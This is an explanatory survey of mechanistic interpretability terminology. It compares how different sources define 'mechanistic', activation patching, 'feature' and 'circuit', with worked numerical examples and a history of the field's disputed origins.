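In the narrow cultural sense, whether a paper counts as mechanistic depends on how its lead authors entered the field, not on its method. For example, Geiger and colleagues swapped activations between inputs in a 2020 study, which they presented at BlackboxNLP, a workshop run by language researchers. Their study is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense but not in the narrow cultural one. The table compares it with three typical kinds of study.

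| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues' study | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SAE study from the newer community that labels latents without intervening | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probe trained by language researchers, with no intervention | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Language researchers' tests of a model's answers alone | No | No | No | Yes |

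Saphra and Wiegreffe give Nanda's glossary as an example of the confusion. Nanda lists activation patching as a mechanistic technique and credits it to the paper on ROME, the fact-editing method. But he lists ROME itself as non-mechanistic, although its inventors used activation patching to decide where to edit. He could defend this by arguing that editing a fact and explaining how the model recalls it are different goals, but he doesn't. Elsewhere in the glossary, he says the field differs from other interpretability research in its culture and research taste.

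Some researchers want an even stricter definition than the narrow technical one, requiring a complete causal path from input to output. Most early work in the field doesn't meet this requirement. For example, given "ABABA", induction heads find what followed an earlier "A" and so help the model predict "B". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, a complete explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns what the heads find into a prediction.

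By 2025 Nanda had a different answer. When a reader asked whether "mechanistic" requires a causal explanation, he replied that the definition had drifted, and that he treats rigour and the use of a model's internals as separate questions. He called causal intervention one powerful form of rigour. A probe that researchers have checked against random labels uses internals and has some rigour, even without causal intervention. A well-controlled test of a chatbot's answers can be rigorous without using internals.

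The two questions are more informative than a single label, but they don't determine which papers belong in a survey, because rigour comes in degrees. Barez and colleagues set a clear boundary by requiring that work examine a model's internals and intervene on them, but this excludes careful work that only observes them.

In the antibody study, Haque and colleagues used a linear classifier to find SAE latents that matched antibody properties, such as which gene segment a sequence came from. This step is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense. They then intervened by increasing the latents' strength while the model generated sequences. The intervention showed that, with one common SAE design, latents that closely matched a property did not reliably control it, though a reader who saw only the matches could easily have assumed that they did.

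### Activation patching and its other names

In the 2024 reading list, Nanda gives four other names for activation patching and asks why researchers can't agree on one. They are causal mediation analysis, interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation. In all of them, a researcher replaces an internal activation partway through a run and measures the change in the output. Barez and colleagues write the effect as

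$$s_S(x) = M\big(f_\theta(x)\big) - M\big(f_\theta(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $x$ the input, $S$ the component under test, $\tilde{h}_S$ the replacement activation and $M$ a score for the output. The methods differ mainly in where $\tilde{h}_S$ comes from and what the researcher wants to find out.

Nanda's example uses a contrast pair, two prompts that are as similar as possible apart from the behaviour of interest. The prompts are "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Babe Ruth plays the sport of". Let $M$ be the model's score for "basketball" minus its score for "baseball". Suppose, with invented numbers, that component A contributes 3 to $M$ on the Jordan prompt and −3 on the Ruth prompt, while the rest of the model contributes 1 and −1, for totals of 4 and −4. In a real model, changing A's output would also change what later components contribute.

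| Name | Replacement | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | A's Jordan value, copied into the Ruth run | Which component carries the difference between the prompts? | $M$ rises from −4 to 2 |
| Causal mediation analysis | The same | How much of the effect of changing the name passes through A? | 6 of the total 8 |
| Interchange intervention | The same | Does A behave as a proposed explanation predicts, for example by storing the sport? | The answer switches to basketball, as predicted |
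| Causal tracing | Noise scrambles the name in the Jordan prompt, then A gets its original value back | Which component can restore the lost answer? | $M$ rises from 0 to 3, if the noise had reduced both contributions to 0 |
| Resample ablation | A's value from a random prompt, here 0.5, put into the Jordan run | Does the behaviour depend on A? | $M$ falls from 4 to 1.5 |

The measured effect of A is 6, 3 or 2.5 depending on the method, although A works the same way in each case. Two papers' numbers are therefore comparable only if the papers used comparable replacements.

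The choice of replacement also affects what a result means. Both prompts in the contrast pair are in English and concern an athlete's sport, so swapping activations between them isolates which sport it is. Nanda notes that adding noise is less work than finding a good second prompt, which can be hard. However, noise controls for less and may produce activations unlike any the model normally has. Using a random prompt can change the language and topic along with the sport.

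Authors use the names inconsistently. According to Nanda, the ROME paper uses "causal tracing" for both adding noise and changing prompts, though it focuses on noise. Barez and colleagues allow the replacement activation to be zero or an average, so their "activation patching" also includes ordinary ablation.

Researchers can also patch just one direction of an activation. Nanda recommends a paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues on how this can mislead. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first affects the output but is always 0, while the second has no effect on the output but is 1 for Jordan and −1 for Ruth. Jordan's activation is then (0, 1) and Ruth's is (0, −1). If a researcher replaces the part of Ruth's activation along the direction (1, 1) with Jordan's, this adds (1, 1) to Ruth's activation and gives (1, 0). The change in the first coordinate changes the output, so the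 direction appears to carry the sport, although the model never uses it that way.

Sources also disagree about the technique's origin. Nanda says in the glossary that the 2022 ROME paper introduced activation patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had each applied it to neural networks in 2020. The glossary is therefore wrong, unless "activation patching" means only the version in the ROME paper. Neither source establishes who first used the phrase.

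Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Zhang and Nanda when they define the technique. A reader who takes the nearest citation as the origin could therefore date the technique to 2020, 2022 or 2024, depending on which document they read. Barez and colleagues don't claim that the 2024 paper came first. Authors often cite a paper because it explains a method well.

The other names are partly associated with different research groups. Barez and colleagues cite Geiger and colleagues for interchange interventions, and Nanda associates resample ablation with the research group Redwood. A reader who searches for only one name can miss what another group has learned about the same operation.

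### Earlier research missing from the guides

Activation patching is one case in a wider dispute over the field's history. Saphra and Wiegreffe complain that popular tutorials and guides often begin their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022, and cite Nanda's 2024 list as one example. The Circuits researchers turned to language in 2021, but language researchers had been training probes since 2016. They had also linked single neurons to sentiment in 2017 and used interventions to connect attention heads with grammar in 2019. BlackboxNLP, first held in 2018, had quickly become one of the most popular workshops at their conferences.

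Tracing a term to its source credits earlier researchers and can also show newcomers which problems are already known. By 2019, researchers had found that some probing methods seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model's representations. They responded with better baselines and simpler probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of the old criticisms of probes, including the lack of causal evidence, also apply to SAEs, so newcomers who read only work from 2021 onward may have to rediscover these problems. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, joked in 2023 about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov complained that a paper on controlling language models had ignored about five years of relevant work.

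Nanda meant the 2024 reading list to get people up to speed quickly, not to review the literature or record who came first, so it doesn't need to trace the history. The same defence doesn't work for the glossary, because "introduced in the ROME paper" is a historical claim and readers will take it as one. The glossary does describe older methods, including probing, with a pointer to a literature review, and saliency maps. But they appear under "Non-MI Techniques", with a warning that this isn't Nanda's main area of expertise, so a newcomer could easily skip them.

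Another reply is that the newer community brought people, money and attention to interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree, crediting it with the field's new popularity, and they don't want its energy taken for granted. They also accept that some of its findings were new. For instance, earlier studies had described single attention heads, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact. These contributions don't excuse a wrong attribution, but they are a reason not to treat the newer research as mere repetition.

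Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the clash ended well, with both sides reconsidering and combining their methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe were more cautious in 2024. They saw more shared speakers and interests, but the newer community still mostly avoided the specialised language venues. One obstacle had been the venues' rule on posting papers before review, but the organisers have since changed that rule.

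The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, fills much of the gap. They begin their history with a 1969 study of what certain networks could and couldn't compute, and continue with Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on distributed representations. They describe the probing research of 2016 to 2019 and the debate over whether attention patterns explain a model's answers. They also connect today's circuits to work in the 1990s that described a network's computation as states and the transitions between them. They consider much of this work part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, even though it predates the name.

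The correction is less complete in the chapter on circuits, where the definition of activation patching mentions neither of the 2020 papers. Someone who opens the survey just to look up activation patching won't learn that language researchers were studying the insides of models long before 2021, which is covered in the history on pages 9–12.

### Steps for tracing any term

Path patching is a good term to practice on. It is a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for it.

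1. **Copy the definition, its citation and the date.** Check whether the document has changed since publication, because someone may have added the entry later.
2. **Collect other names for the idea.** Glossaries and annotated lists are good for this. Include broader and narrower terms, such as "activation patching" and "direct path patching".
3. **Open the cited work and find out what it did.** It may have invented the idea, named it, explained it or simply used it.
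4. **Look for an older document that already contains the term.** Nanda's glossary, from December 2022, credits path patching to *Interpretability in the Wild*, the paper on the sentence about John and Mary. If the entry dates from then, the 2023 paper can't be the first source.
5. **Search under every name, and in more than one place.** Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that databases miss blog posts and papers that don't use the field's name, so search LessWrong and the BlackboxNLP proceedings as well.
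6. **Check a history by someone from another community.** Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper is a good choice for language models, and the first chapter by Barez and colleagues for older networks.
7. **Compare the definitions along the route.** If the meaning changed, as it did with universality, record both versions and their dates.
8. **Record how strong each link is.** "Cites", "has an author in common" and "uses similar wording" are different claims. Unless a source documents who coined the term, write "earliest use found" instead of "first use".

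## What a source means by "feature"

"Feature" has several meanings in current use, sometimes in the same document, so the features that two papers report in the same layer may be different kinds of thing. This makes it harder to interpret than "universality", whose meaning changed over time and can usually be worked out from a source's date.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four uses of "feature" in mechanistic interpretability alone: neurons, directions, dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the nodes of a circuit. They call dictionary entries the dominant use today, but adopt a broader definition of their own. The table lists their definition alongside six others.

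| Source | A feature is |
|---|---|
| *Zoom In* (2020) | A function that turns an input into one number, in practice a direction and often a single neuron |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) | A property of the input that a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron |
| Nanda's glossary (2022) | A property of an input, or of part of one |
| Bereska and Gavves (2024) | A unit of the network's representations with no simpler, distinct parts |
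| Naseem (2026) | A direction in activation space |
| Joshi and colleagues (2026) | A subspace, meaning a line, plane or larger flat space through the origin |
| Barez and colleagues (2026) | A geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it |

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues rejected two other definitions before choosing theirs. Counting any function of the input as a feature seemed too broad, because it would include "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. Counting only properties that people understand seemed too narrow, because a network that predicts protein shapes might rely on a chemical structure nobody understands yet. They admitted that their own choice was slightly circular and warned against settling on a definition too early.

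The seven definitions differ in whether a feature belongs to the input or to the model, whether a person has to understand it, and whether it has to affect what the model does.

### In the input or in the model

Nanda uses "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as "this text is Python code", which is true or false whether or not a network reads the text. Nanda adds that people normally use the word only for properties that the model represents internally and that recur across inputs. They would call "this is a dog" a feature, but not "this is that particular photograph from the training data".

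This leaves open how the model represents the property, so Nanda uses a separate term, "features as directions", for the hypothesis that the model represents it along a direction. In one of Nanda's examples of an alternative, a single number is 0.4 for feature A, 0.6 for B and 1.0 for C. A later layer could compute which feature is present, but a larger number would not mean more of any feature, so the features do not correspond to directions.

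Naseem, Joshi and colleagues, and Barez and colleagues define a feature as something inside the model. A March 2025 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread does too, describing features as interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations. Under such a definition, "the model has no French feature" means that the activations contain no suitable structure. Under Nanda's definition, French is still a property of the text, and the sentence means that the model doesn't represent it.

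*Zoom In* falls between the two, because a neuron is part of the model but its activation also depends on the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* puts the feature in the input but defines it by what a larger network would do, so nobody can tell whether "French" is a feature by studying only the network at hand.

### Whether a person has to understand it

The glossary in *Zoom In* defines "feature" separately from "meaningful feature", which is one that responds to a property someone can put into words. Under these definitions, few features might turn out to be meaningful. Olah and colleagues use the broader definition when they write that researchers can still study "such features", meaning neurons that respond to several unrelated inputs.

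Nanda reports that people often use "feature" interchangeably with "interpretable feature", but is unsure whether the patterns behind adversarial examples count as interpretable. Adversarial examples are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier changes its answer. The classifier seems to pick up subtle patterns that people can't detect but that help predict the right label on new images. Bereska and Gavves could call these patterns features without deciding whether they are interpretable, because their definition doesn't mention people and they want to allow for representations that differ from human concepts.

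In the November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues use "feature" in two senses. They introduce it as a broad term for any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. Their formal definition requires only a concept, which they define as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. A structure that represents something no person has a word for is therefore a feature under the formal definition but not under the introductory one. They say that most research deals with concepts people readily understand, so the human-interpretable sense is the safer guess when they describe other researchers' results.

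The wider sense is hard to apply. To show that a structure predicts the concept "blue", researchers can read the text and mark where blue comes up. For a concept nobody can describe, they may have no evidence of its presence except the structure's own activation, so the test would be circular. They would need other evidence, such as the same structure appearing in a second model or having the same effect in many contexts.

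### Whether it has to affect behaviour

Only Barez and colleagues build causal relevance into the definition. In their definition, strengthening or suppressing a structure that stands for a concept should change the behaviour associated with that concept. Joshi and colleagues also care about causes, but they define a feature purely as a geometric structure and treat whether it has any meaning or effect as a separate question for experiments.

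Barez and colleagues sort experiments on a model's activations by the kind of claim they support, using a chat model's refusals as the example. If refusals can be predicted from an activation, that supports the claim that refusal is readable there. If changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, that supports a causal claim about the prompts tested. Neither result supports a claim about what change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that got past its safeguards. An author who writes "the refusal feature" could be making any of these three claims. Barez and colleagues add that even a direction that reliably controls refusal need not be the only structure involved, because the model may represent refusal across several layers and components.

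Nanda comes close to a behavioural requirement by listing, among a feature's key properties, that it should be useful for computing the model's output. But Nanda explains "useful" as having mutual information with the correct output, meaning that knowing the feature tells you something about that output. A property can carry information about the right answer without the model using it. Suppose a layer's second coordinate is 1 for French text and 0 otherwise, and no later weight uses it. A probe can then detect French perfectly, but setting the coordinate to zero doesn't change the model's output. The problem also arises in practice, since Joshi and colleagues cite research which found that how easily a probe extracts a property doesn't track how much the model depends on it.

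### Four cases

The unread French coordinate is a good test of the definitions. So are the days of the week, which Engels and colleagues found arranged in a circle in some language models. Barez and colleagues cite this finding as evidence that linear directions don't describe every representation.

If the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a unit circle, neighboring days are about 51° apart. With Monday at (1, 0), the position along Monday's direction is 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. Distinguishing the days in each pair requires a second direction at right angles to the first. With both directions, moving forward one day is a turn of about 51° from any starting day.

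The remaining cases are an SAE latent that nobody can name and a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For Naseem's definition, the table uses Joshi and colleagues' fuller wording for features as directions, in which the measurement along the direction varies systematically with some property of interest.

| Source | Days on a circle | French coordinate that nothing reads | Latent nobody can name | Cat and car neuron |
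|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In* | Not as a whole, but each direction across it is a feature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | Each day is, if a larger network would give it a neuron | French is, on the same condition | What it tracks is, on the same condition | No, cats and cars are separate features |
| Nanda | Each day is | French is | Unclear | No, cats and cars are separate features |
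| Bereska and Gavves | Yes, if it has no simpler parts | Yes, if it has no simpler parts | Yes, if it has no simpler parts | No |
| Naseem | No | Yes | Not until someone finds the property | Yes, for each meaning |
| Joshi and colleagues | Yes, as a plane | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barez and colleagues | Yes, if changing it affects behaviour to do with days | No | Yes by the formal definition, no by the text around it | Yes, for each meaning, if changing it affects both |

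The last cell is surprising because Barez and colleagues introduce features as an alternative to neurons with several meanings. However, their definition doesn't limit a structure to one concept. The neuron meets the definition for both cats and cars if its activation helps to predict each of them and changing it affects the model's behaviour with both.

Few papers define "feature", but readers can usually infer the meaning from a paper's methods and phrasing. A feature that a model "represents" is probably a property of the input, while one that "fires" or that someone "steers" is inside the model. In a paper that trains an SAE, features are almost always dictionary entries. In a diagram of how a model reached an answer, they are the nodes, which may also be dictionary entries. When the evidence is a probe's accuracy, the author has found a direction that predicts something but may not know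 whether the model uses it.

### Counting features in two dimensions

The definition also determines how many features there are, as the earlier example of three features 120° apart in a plane shows. Their directions, each of length 1, are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation is the sum of the directions for whichever properties are present.

As before, if only the first property is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative readings leaves just that property. If the first two are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both properties still show up, but at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel, the activation is (0, 0), and every reading is zero, just as when none is present.

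There are several defensible answers to how many features this plane holds:

| What counts as a feature | Number |
|---|---|
| A coordinate of the activation | 2 |
| A property that the activation represents | 3 |
| A direction that the next layer reads, if it reads only the first two | 2 |
| Any direction at all | Unlimited |

The third row shows how a direction that nothing reads can still pass a causal test. Suppose the first property is present and a researcher adds the third direction. The activation moves from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.87), so the reading for the first property drops from 1 to 0.5 and the model's output may change. Any such change happens only because the directions overlap. Barez and colleagues' definition rules this out if applied strictly, because the change must affect behaviour associated with the third property.

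Even the count of three features depends on the data. If exactly one property is present in every input, the activations are always at one of three points on a circle. A network that represented one property with three values, such as the colour of a traffic light, could produce the same points. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available evidence can't separate. Inputs with two properties present would help distinguish the two explanations in this case. If the model handles (0.5, 0.87) as a mixture of the first two properties, three features is the better description.

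A larger model may also have more features because it divides things more finely. Nanda describes "neuron splitting", where one model has a single feature for any character in a hexadecimal number (a number written with sixteen different symbols instead of ten) and a larger model has a feature for each of the sixteen characters. Under Bereska and Gavves's definition, it is unclear whether the original feature was ever a feature, since it turned out to have simpler parts.

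### Features and latents

Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary before training. A report of a million features may therefore mean only that someone trained a dictionary with a million entries. This is one reason some authors, including Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, call the entries "latents", a term that leaves open whether the original model uses anything like them.

"Latent" can also mislead readers. In causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover hidden causes from data, latent factors are the real causes that generated the data. Joshi and colleagues, who write for readers in both that field and interpretability, use "latent" in this sense. An SAE latent is only a candidate for something real, so readers who apply the causal meaning to it will mistake a guess for an established fact.

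The distinction matters more because training doesn't always produce the same dictionary. Different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations perfectly. Suppose a layer has one neuron each for red, blue, circle and triangle, and every input is a coloured shape. A red circle then sets the red and circle neurons to 1. One dictionary could have entries for the two colours and the two shapes, and add two of them to rebuild each input. Another could have an entry for each of the four combinations, such as red circle, and use only one per input.

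Both dictionaries have four entries and reconstruct the activations without error, but training penalises the total strength of the entries in use. For a red circle, the first dictionary uses two entries at strength 1, for a total of 2. The second uses one entry, with a strength of about 1.41 if dictionary entries have length 1, because the activation has length √2. Training therefore favours the combinations, even if every later layer uses colour and shape separately. The size of the dictionary can also affect which entries training produces, since with ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary of 20 entries has room for the separate properties but not for all 100 combinations.

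Experiments on real models show the same problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the SAEs had about 131,000 latents each but shared only about 30% of them. The rest may still be meaningful. If a model has far more features than the dictionary has entries, each training run may find a different selection, so a feature's absence from one dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

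The entries aren't always the smallest units either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of a first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The Einstein latent isn't a feature by Bereska and Gavves's definition, though most papers on SAEs would call it one.

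Researchers often have a language model describe a latent and then check whether the description predicts when the latent activates on new text. Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful prediction is evidence that the description summarizes when the latent is active, but not that the latent has a causal role. They also cite work in which such descriptions scored well on random structure, so a good score is useful only when compared with the score for a suitable random baseline.

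### The return to neurons in 2026

*Towards Monosemanticity*, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023, concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in its one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

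Cammarata's October 2026 estimate for the open language model Qwen3-32B counts each neuron's positive and negative sides, or "poles", separately. It puts the share of poles with one main job at about 90%. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The share of neurons with a single meaning could be much lower. If the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side. That 81% would include neurons whose two jobs are unrelated, and by *Zoom In*'s standard those neurons would respond to unrelated things.

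Cammarata also returned to the image classifier InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons when researchers first studied it. After changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were broadly interpretable too. Smaller networks had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds.

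This weakens the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which assumes that a large enough network will give each feature its own neuron. In these experiments, whether neurons were interpretable depended on the architecture, and size mostly affected how specific they were. A property might therefore get its own neuron in one architecture but not in another of the same size.

Much of the rise in the numbers depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata calls the process recursive generalization and counts the later meanings as offshoots. This is convincing when researchers have watched the neuron develop during training, but less so when they work backwards from a finished neuron, because they can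 probably find some chain of associations between most pairs of meanings. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues has firmer tests, all on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They avoid the problem of related meanings by grouping a neuron's activations according to what causes them and how later parts of the model use them. Most neurons had one such group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. To test whether written descriptions capture what a neuron does, they had a model guess the neuron's activation at each token from its description alone, then replaced the real activations with the guesses. This undid 73% of the reversible damage from removing the neuron. Descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

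Tigges and colleagues' other main finding was that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs few neurons at a time. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP sections, and they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the sections the model chose. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked this on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in prediction error as in the original test. Ordinary models needed a larger share of their neurons, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model down to 21.5% in the largest. The largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has so many more. An explanation of a single prediction may therefore be very long even if each neuron is easy to understand.

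In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from November, Shone and Dunlap study what MLP neurons add to the residual stream. Each neuron adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, whatever makes it fire. The word "John" doesn't appear in the automatic description of when their "John" neuron fires. They use the Jacobian lens to interpret these vectors, and test their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

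They found that a neuron's contribution kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. These results depend partly on how well the lens translates vectors into words. Anthropic reported in October that text positions with very noisy gradients can distort the lens, and that an improved version also filters out spurious words.

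Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This is compatible with older findings that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because it concerns what a neuron adds to the output rather than what activates it. By Nanda's definition, the "John" neuron responds to at least two features, since a password cracker and a Gospel are different properties of a text, but what it adds to the output has one meaning. None of the seven definitions describes a feature by its contribution to the output alone, so a reader comparing figures for interpretable neurons has to check whether the researchers examined what activates the neurons or what they add to the output.

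These results also don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, which needs compression much more. Linsefors argues that having it in the MLP neurons as well would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. This is mainly a theoretical argument about well-trained models that are close to full capacity, but it fits the new evidence on neurons.

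The standard introduction starts with neurons that have several meanings, gives superposition as the cause, and presents SAEs as the remedy. After the 2026 work, an introduction should still explain superposition, but specify whether it is describing the residual stream or an MLP's hidden layer. It can no longer use the car feature among InceptionV1's dog neurons as a settled example, because one of the people who found it now thinks they misread it. It should also present neurons as possible features to test, not as units that researchers have already ruled out. Barez and colleagues still motivate features mainly by the failure of neurons, but their definition needs no change. A neuron's axis is a geometric structure, as any other direction is, so a neuron that predicts "blue" and changes what the model writes about blue things is a feature under that definition.

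## What a source means by "circuit"

Many authors define circuits in terms of features, so the disagreement over what "feature" means also affects what "circuit" means. Authors also disagree about what connects a circuit's parts, whether a circuit explains one answer or a whole kind of task, and which test it has to pass. Two papers can therefore report different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model without either being wrong.

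### Circuits read from the weights

*Zoom In* (Olah et al.) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, meaning a selection of its nodes and of the edges that connect them. The nodes are neurons or directions, and the edges are the weights between nodes in neighbouring layers.

One of their examples is a neuron that detects curves. It takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a 5 × 5 grid of weights for each one. If the earlier detector has the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve, so the later neuron fires when short pieces of curve line up. Detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it through negative weights. This account applies to every image, because the weights stay the same. Olah and colleagues tested it by setting all the weights by hand, and their version behaved much like the original. They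 also expect anyone who understands a circuit to be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the word for two parts of a single attention head. The QK circuit determines which tokens the head takes information from, and the OV circuit determines how that information changes the prediction of the next token. Both are products of matrices:

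$$\text{QK} = W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E \qquad\qquad \text{OV} = W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

Here $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, $W_U$ turns vectors into a score for each possible next token, and the middle matrices belong to the head. Each product is a table with a row and a column for every token.

For example, suppose a head looks back from "in" to "keep" and raises the score of "mind", which helps complete "keep it in mind". If the same head also helps complete "keep it at bay", it must raise "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at" too, because the OV circuit depends only on the word the head looked back to. Elhage and colleagues derived the tables from the model's equations, so they needed no experiment to establish them. However, the derivation covers only simplified transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers.

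### Circuits for a task

Nanda's glossary has the loosest definition. A circuit is the part of a model, including weights and nonlinear functions, that does some understandable computation to produce later features from earlier ones. Nanda calls a circuit end-to-end if it runs from the model's input to its output. The curve circuit isn't, because it stops at a neuron. Nanda gives no test for whether a computation is understandable, so what counts as a circuit depends largely on who is judging.

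In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced a stricter approach. They studied how GPT-2 Small finishes sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, where "John" appears a second time as the giver and the next word should be "Mary". The nodes in their circuit are attention heads at particular positions in the sentence, and the edges are the interactions between heads. They point out that this is coarser than Olah and colleagues' definition, since a head is a component rather than a feature.

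Their circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Of the three main groups, one detects that "John" appears twice, another stops later heads from attending to "John", and the last copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. The circuit also depends on the model's MLP layers, all of which Wang and colleagues left in place. When they removed every MLP layer except the first, the model could no longer do the task.

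Other researchers use SAE latents as nodes. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) keeps the latents whose estimated effect on the output passes a threshold, then measures how much of the model's behaviour they reproduce, with 1 as a perfect score. For two kinds of sentence that are ambiguous until a later word, the circuits in a Gemma model scored 0.07 and 0.23, while one in the small model Pythia-70m scored 3.48. Lowering the threshold moved the score slowly and unevenly towards 1. A graph of clearly labelled latents can therefore leave out most of what produces the behaviour.

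### A graph for one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. Each graph explains a single answer, such as a model continuing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". They draw the graph in a modified version of the model, where they replace the MLP layers with a transcoder trained to imitate them using features that are easier to interpret. The best modified version of their small test model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of prompts.

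To study one prompt, they add back the transcoder's errors and fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run, so the substitute's output matches the original model's exactly. In the resulting graph, the nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. An edge is the amount one node contributes to another. For example, a feature with activation 2 and a connection of weight 0.5 adds 1 to the next feature's input. The full graph can have millions of edges, so they prune it, which typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth.

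In the example, three main paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the letters D, A and G. "National" seems to do very little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acts by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graph can't show because the attention patterns are fixed. In Elhage and colleagues' terms, the graph includes the OV circuits but leaves out the QK circuits.

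The substitute is built to match the original on that prompt, so a match can't count as evidence. Ameisen and colleagues instead changed a feature's strength in the real model and checked whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 is perfect agreement. The same changes had similar effects in the substitute and the real model one layer later, but the effects diverged over further layers.

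| Source | Nodes | Edges | Covers | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | Neurons or directions | Weights between neighbouring layers | Any input | Predict the effect of editing the weights |
| Elhage and colleagues | Tokens | Entries in a head's QK or OV table | Any input | None needed in the simplified models, because the tables follow from the equations |
| Nanda | Features | Weights and nonlinear functions | Not specified | The computation is understandable |
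| Wang and colleagues | Heads at particular positions | Interactions between heads | A task | Faithfulness, completeness and minimality |
| *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* | SAE latents | Effects of one latent on another | A task | Faithfulness |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Transcoder features, tokens, errors and outputs | Contribution of one node to another | One prompt | Change features in the real model |

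### The 2026 survey's definition

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation whose parts jointly contribute to a particular computation or behaviour. The nodes can be components, such as heads and MLP layers, or units of representation, such as features, and the edges represent the flow of information. This definition covers most of the entries in the table, but it includes no test for whether a subgraph qualifies, so a reader still has to find out which test a paper used.

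They also distinguish a circuit from a mechanism. The mechanism is the organisation inside the model that produces the behaviour, and the circuit is a description of it. This distinction is helpful because two circuits can then describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail, and a circuit can describe a mechanism badly.

Barez and colleagues divide research on circuits into two kinds, using terms from a 2026 paper by Wu and Barez. Capability circuit discovery looks for a minimal set of components that is enough to reproduce an ability across a dataset, as Wang and colleagues did to explain how GPT-2 Small usually picks the right name. Query-level circuit discovery traces how features produce the answer to one input. An attribution graph does this, and can explain why a model wrote "DAG" on one occasion. A step in a query-level graph may play no part in the model's answer to another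 prompt, while a capability circuit can miss components that matter for only a few prompts. Neither term fits the curve circuit or the QK and OV circuits, which describe weights and apply to any input.

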